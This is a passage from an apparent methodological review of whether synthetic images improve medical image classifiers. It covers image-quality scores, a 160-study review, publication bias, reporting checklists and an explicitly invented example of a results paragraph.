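The correlation between FID and gain is −0.96 across all nine checkpoints but exactly zero within each generator. The overall correlation therefore comes from differences between generators, and FID would not help a team choose among the diffusion model's checkpoints.

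The pooled correlation is also weaker evidence than a correlation across nine independent points, because its nine points come from only three generators. The generators may differ in other ways that affect the classifier, such as pretraining on outside images. If the diffusion model had been pretrained and the GANs had not, pretraining could explain both the low FID and the classifier's gain.

Pooling datasets can also hide a relationship. *Eliminating Registration Bias in Synthetic CT Generation* (2026) compared image scores with clinicians' ratings of synthetic CT scans, which a model generates from another scan of the same patient. In one dataset, scans with larger pixel errors received higher ratings (correlation 0.57, p < 0.001). The other dataset showed no significant correlation, and the correlation in the combined data was small and not significant. The datasets differed in how the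 reference scans were aligned with the patient's other scan, which probably changed what a small pixel error meant. Only one score, which measures the information two images share, correlated positively with ratings in both datasets, but only modestly (0.29 and 0.31).

A convincing test of a quality score would use many generators, train each one several times, and report how the score correlates with the classifier's gain, both across generators and across training runs of the same generator.

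### Screening and shortlisting

Quality scores can help a team discard generators that have plainly failed. Very low recall suggests that a generator keeps producing the same few images, and a very high FID can mean it has barely learned. In the skin-lesion experiments, the team used FID to avoid under-trained configurations. A loose cut-off is safer, because a strict one would have thrown out the StyleGAN3 checkpoints that gave the better classifiers.

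A quick classifier test on real validation images is a better guide for choosing among the remaining generators. Kumarasinghe and colleagues trained 193 classifiers in their first experiment by freezing a pretrained network and changing only its last layer. A network whose layers are all trained may respond differently to the same images, so the final comparison should use the classifier the team plans to build.

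No image-quality score can replace a classifier test, because it describes only the images, not the classifier or the real data the classifier already has. In the skin-lesion benchmark, Swin-B scored 0.055 higher with the images chosen by FID than in its real-only run, while ResNet-50 showed no difference, even though the images came from the same configuration and had the same FID in both cases. The size of that contrast is uncertain because each real-only figure comes from a single run.

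## Surveys of published studies, and how to report weak and negative results

Most published tests of synthetic training images report a gain. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues collected many of these tests in their October 2026 review, and the review's medians are the best available guide to the size of a typical published gain. The typical true gain may be smaller, depending on how well researchers ran the studies and which results they published.

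### The review of 160 studies

The team searched PubMed, Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Embase for articles published between January 2020 and September 2025. Of 7,302 records, 160 studies met the criteria, which required them to generate new images from human medical data and report at least one score for a model trained on those images. The team excluded preprints, conference papers, non-English articles, and models that turn one kind of scan into another. It also excluded microscopy, which rules out studies like CytoDiff and the bone marrow study. The 2018 liver-lesion study is too old for the review, and the 2026 brain MRI and emphysema studies are too recent.

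For each matched pair of arms, the team calculated the relative change:

change = 100 × (score with synthetic images − score with real images) / score with real images

| Measure | Median change when synthetic images joined the real ones |
|---|---|
| Precision | +7.8% |
| F1 | +5.5% |
| Sensitivity | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | +4.3% |
| AUROC | +4.0% |
| Specificity | +1.5% |
| Dice coefficient (overlap between two outlines) | +1.2% |

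Models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than those trained on real ones. The median Dice coefficient fell by 10.2%. AUROC also fell, and accuracy fell by less.

These are percentages of the baseline score, not percentage points. A 4.3% rise is 3.4 points from a baseline accuracy of 0.80 and 2.6 points from 0.60. A classifier that is already more than 96% accurate cannot improve by 4.3%. Very low baselines can produce very large percentages. The chest X-ray classifier whose F1 rose from 0.010 to 0.161 improved by 1,510%.

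The measured gain also depends on whether the baseline includes classical augmentation. The review treated classical augmentation as a separate kind of training set, and its medians compare synthetic images with the original real ones. Flips and rotations alone may therefore provide some of the median gain. In the liver-lesion study, synthetic images improved accuracy by 50% relative to no augmentation, but by only 9% relative to classical augmentation.

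#### Why there is no pooled estimate

The medians count every comparison equally, and one study can contribute several. A meta-analysis would weight each result by its precision. Suppose one study finds a gain of 6 points on 100 test images and another finds a gain of 0.5 points on 10,000. The simple average is 3.25 points. Weighting by the inverse of the squared standard error gives the second study about 100 times the weight of the first, and the average falls to 0.55 points.

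More than 80% of the studies did not fully report their sample size and a measure of variance, so the team could not calculate such weights. The studies also differed too much in their diseases, scans and methods for a pooled figure to mean much. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues warn against reading the medians as causal effects.

#### Risk of bias

The team rated each study on seven points, including how well it described the patients, whether it kept generator and validation data separate, and how complete its statistics were. Overall, it rated 60 studies (38%) as low concern, 67 as raising some concerns and 33 as high concern.

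A study could have some concerns on two of the seven points and still be rated "low concern" overall. Only 26 studies were rated low concern for data completeness and statistics, so at least 34 of the 60 studies rated low concern overall had some concerns or worse on that point. None of the seven points covers tuning, training length or the number of conditions tried, so a study with an unfair real-only arm could still get a good rating.

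The ratings were also hard to reproduce. The two reviewers agreed on 55% of their answers before discussing them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17, implying that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 46% of ratings. With partial credit for near misses, kappa was 0.32. The reviewers settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might well have reached a figure other than 38%.

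Microscopy studies have similar problems. *Systematic review of generative adversarial networks (GANs) in cell microscopy* calls experimental design one of the biggest flaws in the studies it covers. The studies differ in their datasets, baselines and measures, and many were published without their code.

### A survey followed by an experiment

Bissoto and colleagues began their 2021 review to learn how to get reliable gains from GAN images, and expanded it when their own experiments showed no reliable improvement. They selected 18 papers from leading conferences and journals, and their summary table gives a change in performance for 17. The table lists only gains for 16 of these, and a range from a loss of 11.3 points to a gain of 13.4 for the other.

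Their own melanoma experiment was much less favourable. They added synthetic images equal to 25%, 50% or 100% of the number of real images, chosen at random, for variety, or by how easily another classifier recognised them. On three test sets of dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying skin scope, the synthetic arms did no better than the real-only arm and often did worse. Results tended to decline as the number of synthetic images rose. Most synthetic arms did significantly better on one set of ordinary clinical photographs, but this was not confirmed on a second set.

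In a further experiment, the team cut the real training set to as little as a sixteenth of its full size, then added images from a GAN trained on all 14,805 real images. They also trained a classifier on the reduced real set alone, the control that the bone marrow and blastocyst studies lacked. On the dermoscopic test sets, none of the mixtures beat the reduced real set, even though theory allows a large gain when the generator has learned from more real images than the classifier, here up to 16 times as many. On both sets of clinical photographs, some mixtures did beat it.

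The real images varied across the ten runs per condition, and the classifier was retrained each time, but the synthetic images stayed the same. Retraining the same GAN or using a modern diffusion model might have given better results. Still, a careful team failed to find a reliable gain in a field where almost every paper reported one. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that flawed protocols may explain the discrepancy, but selective publication could also produce it.

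### How selection creates a gain

Publication bias arises when a study's results affect whether it is published. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) illustrates this with ten teams that test the same promising idea. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, while the other two report that the idea works. Both published papers may be honest, but readers don't see the eight failures.

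The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose synthetic images make no difference and each study measures the gain with a standard error of 1.3 points, which is typical of a test set of 500 images. If every study appears in print, the published gains average zero. If only the positive ones appear, they average

1.3 × √(2/π) = 1.04 points

because √(2/π), or about 0.80, is the mean of the positive half of a standard normal distribution. Stricter selection creates a larger false gain. The last column of this table assumes that only gains with a two-sided p-value below 0.05 appear.

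| True gain | Average published gain, positive results only | Average published gain, significant gains only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 points | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 point | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 points | 2.2 | 3.4 |

When results are selected for significance, the published average is nearly the same whether synthetic images do nothing or add 2 points. The median in the 160-study review is equivalent to 3.4 points for a classifier with an accuracy of 0.80. Strong selection among studies of this size could produce a figure close to that even if the images didn't help. A real gain could also produce it without selection, so we can't tell from the median which explanation is right.

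More small studies would not solve the problem, because they would be selected for publication in the same way, but larger studies would help. If the true gain is zero and the standard error is 0.3 points, the positive results average only 0.24 points.

### Is there evidence of selective reporting?

No one has directly measured selective reporting in studies of synthetic medical images. Doing so would require a record of all the experiments that researchers started, including those they never published. A common indirect check tests whether less precise studies report larger gains. The review reports no such check, which would require standard errors that most of the 160 studies did not provide in full. The review also excluded preprints and conference papers, which may have removed null results that never reached a journal.

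Other fields offer some indirect evidence. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before the results exist. Of the 152 ordinary papers, 96% reported positive results, compared with 44% of the 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the difference, but selective reporting probably explains much of it.

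McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that 93% of these articles claimed to outperform standard methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that negative results go unpublished or are presented as positive.

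*Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) examines AUROC values from PubMed abstracts for signs that researchers reanalyse their data until the score passes a round number such as 0.8. Researchers could do a similar check on studies of synthetic images, using the study-level data that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues have made public. If small gains are common but small losses are almost absent, researchers are probably withholding the losses. A smooth distribution across zero would be reassuring.

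Wording can also make a null result look positive. *Histopathological Assessment of Myocardial Ischemia-Reperfusion Injury Using Transformer-Based Artificial Intelligence* concludes that GAN images provide "stable and modest gains", although neither the increase in validation AUROC from 0.978 to 0.982 nor the increase in F1 from 0.956 to 0.958 was significant. By contrast, Khan and bin Aslam list their null result among the contributions of their brain MRI study. These two examples don't show how common either practice is.

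### What a complete report contains

#### A protocol and one primary outcome

A protocol limits selective reporting only if the team writes it before seeing any test results. For a study of synthetic images, it should specify:

- the split of patients, and who can see the test labels
- the primary outcome: one synthetic condition, one real-only arm, one measure and one test set
- the smallest gain that would matter, and the margin for any claim of equivalence
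- the number of generators and of classifier runs for each
- the rule for rejecting a failed generator
- the statistical test and the correction for secondary outcomes

The team can still use validation images to choose its generator and ratio, as long as it then writes the protocol and registers a dated copy before using the test set.

Registration is less reliable for public datasets, because a team may already have seen the test results by the time it registers. An independent group can prevent this by keeping the test labels private and scoring each team's predictions once. Teams can depart from a registered protocol if they disclose the change. For example, Folguera-Profitós and colleagues registered their review in advance and state that they worked out the detailed groupings after they began extracting data.

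#### All the arms and runs

Readers need the result for every generator, ratio and classifier that the team tried, including those tried only on validation images. Of the 160 reviewed studies, 50 did not report a synthetic-to-real ratio. *A Critical Assessment of Generative Models for Synthetic Data Augmentation* is a good example of a broad comparison, with five generators, five classifiers, several amounts of synthetic data and five seeds for each setting. It also explains that only the GAN has results for the largest amounts because the diffusion models took about ten times as long to generate images.

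Broad comparisons may be the most practical place to report negative results. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* argues that journals cannot publish a separate paper on every failed idea, and that it is hard to judge which ones deserve it. A null result may only mean that the researchers tuned the method badly. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that communicating negative results should become an established part of the field. The two proposals are compatible, since a method that fails in a large and fair comparison has been properly tested.

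Publishing a table of individual runs takes almost no effort and lets others check or extend the analysis, as the blastocyst team's fold results do. The table should give the generator, classifier seed and data split for each run. When the metric is accuracy, it should also give the number of test images that only one arm classified correctly.

#### Intervals for the gain

Many papers give a confidence interval for each arm and leave readers to compare them. Two such intervals can overlap even when the gain is clearly above zero, because they don't account for both arms being tested on the same images. The gain needs its own interval, with a note on whether that interval covers variation between patients, classifier runs and generators.

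If the gain is not significant, researchers should say whether the interval leaves the result inconclusive, supports equivalence within a margin fixed in advance, or rules out a gain large enough to be useful.

#### Harmed classes and failed generators

An average can rise while performance on one disease gets worse, so a report should give the change in performance for every class and important patient group. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* reports the lowest score in any subgroup alongside the average. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the lowest score was 0.17 for the classifier trained on the full real training set alone and 0.31 for one trained on 40,000 real slices plus synthetic ones. The paper also reports that adding the same synthetic slices to only 500 real ones made the classifier worse.

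Failed generators matter because other teams will encounter them too. Suppose four out of five generators add 1 point of accuracy, and the fifth produces near-identical images that lower accuracy by 3 points. A paper that leaves out the fifth reports a gain of 1 point, but a hospital that trains one generator and uses it without checking can expect an average gain of only 0.2 points. If validation images reveal the failure, the hospital can train another generator and loses computing time rather than accuracy. A paper should therefore report how many generators failed and how the team noticed.

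Rejected images are informative too. Noriega Cedeño acknowledges that the brain MRI paper doesn't show the synthetic scans its filter discarded, and that the study didn't test other cut-offs.

The code should cover the whole experiment: the patient split, generator training, filtering, both arms and the statistical analysis. If privacy rules prevent a team from sharing images or generator weights, it can still publish the code and the scores.

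### What the guidelines require

Two general checklists apply to these studies. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) has 44 items for imaging research. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome.

The Synthetic Medical Data Scorecard instead describes a synthetic dataset. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed it in *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), and a journal version, *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation*, followed in 2025. The scorecard has seven quality criteria, including how closely the images match real ones, how varied they are and whether they are anatomically plausible. To show why the anatomy criterion is needed, Zamzmi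 and colleagues present synthetic mammograms that score well on standard measures but appear to have several nipples.

| Good practice | CLAIM | TRIPOD+AI | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol fixed in advance | hypothesis stated in advance; link to the full protocol | link to the protocol and registration, or a statement that there was none | not covered |
| One primary outcome | primary outcomes clear from the abstract, but no limit of one | not covered | not covered |
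| Every arm and ratio | how the team chose the final model | steps in building and tuning the model | not covered |
| Scores for each run | sensitivity to starting conditions, but not each score | not covered | not covered |
| Interval for the gain | intervals for performance, and tests to compare scores | intervals for performance, including key subgroups | task results, with no mention of intervals |
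| Harmed classes | groups with the worst results; analysis of errors | results for key subgroups | failure cases and known biases |
| Failed generators | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Code | statement of availability | statement of availability | access to the dataset and its documentation |

CLAIM requires authors to state, under data sources, whether they used synthetic images. TRIPOD+AI's item on class imbalance requires authors who rebalance the classes to explain how and why they did so, and to state whether they then corrected the model's probabilities. A team that adds synthetic images of a rare disease should report the same details.

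None of the three documents requires a fair real-only arm, so a paper can follow them all and still not show that synthetic images helped. Collins and colleagues say that their checklist covers reporting and does not measure quality. The Scorecard has a section for performance on a task, but a dataset can do well on all seven criteria without improving a classifier. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, released software for assessing six of the seven. They say its output is meant to support, not replace, expert judgment on whether a dataset is suitable.

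Researchers often don't follow the checklists. Across 138 articles on AI for glioma MRI, the average CLAIM score was 20 out of 42 (*Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies*). Piffer (2024) surveyed work on small medical image datasets and found that fewer than half of the studies complied with 13 of the 37 items in an earlier version of TRIPOD.

A study can also get a high total while omitting the most important items. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, studies met 73% of the CLAIM items on average. But none of the studies was registered, had an accessible protocol or included an external test, and few reported uncertainty. Tejani and colleagues note that they did not design CLAIM as a scoring system.

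### A model results paragraph

This paragraph reports an imaginary chest X-ray study with one supported gain, one inconclusive result and one harm. All of its numbers are invented.

> The primary outcome specified in the protocol was AUROC for pneumonia in 6,000 test patients from the hospital that supplied the training images, 600 of whom had pneumonia. Both arms used classical augmentation and the same number of optimiser steps. Adding one synthetic X-ray per real one raised AUROC from 0.842 to 0.860, a gain of 0.018 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.028). The average gains with the five generators were 0.011, 0.015, 0.017, 0.021 and 0.026. A sixth generator was excluded because it failed the protocol's check on validation images; including it would reduce the gain to 0.014. At a second hospital, where 90 of 900 patients had pneumonia, the gain was 0.010 (−0.012 to +0.032). This result is inconclusive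 because the interval includes both a loss and a larger gain than at the first hospital. Synthetic X-rays made the classifier worse at detecting pneumothorax. At the first hospital, sensitivity fell from 81.0% to 76.5%, a loss of 4.5 points (1.4 to 7.6; p = 0.009 after Holm's correction for two secondary outcomes), while specificity was 90% in both arms. Among the 400 patients with pneumothorax, the classifier missed 18 more cases on average. All intervals cover variation between patients, classifier runs and generators. The appendix contains the score of every run, the validation results for all four ratios tried, and the code.

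A less careful team could use the same results to write that synthetic X-rays "significantly improved pneumonia detection by 2.1%, with a further improvement at an external hospital". Both figures behind that sentence are correct, but it presents an inconclusive result as a success and leaves out the missed cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The loss belongs in the abstract alongside the gain, because a hospital using the classifier for both diseases has to decide whether better pneumonia detection is worth missing more collapsed lungs.
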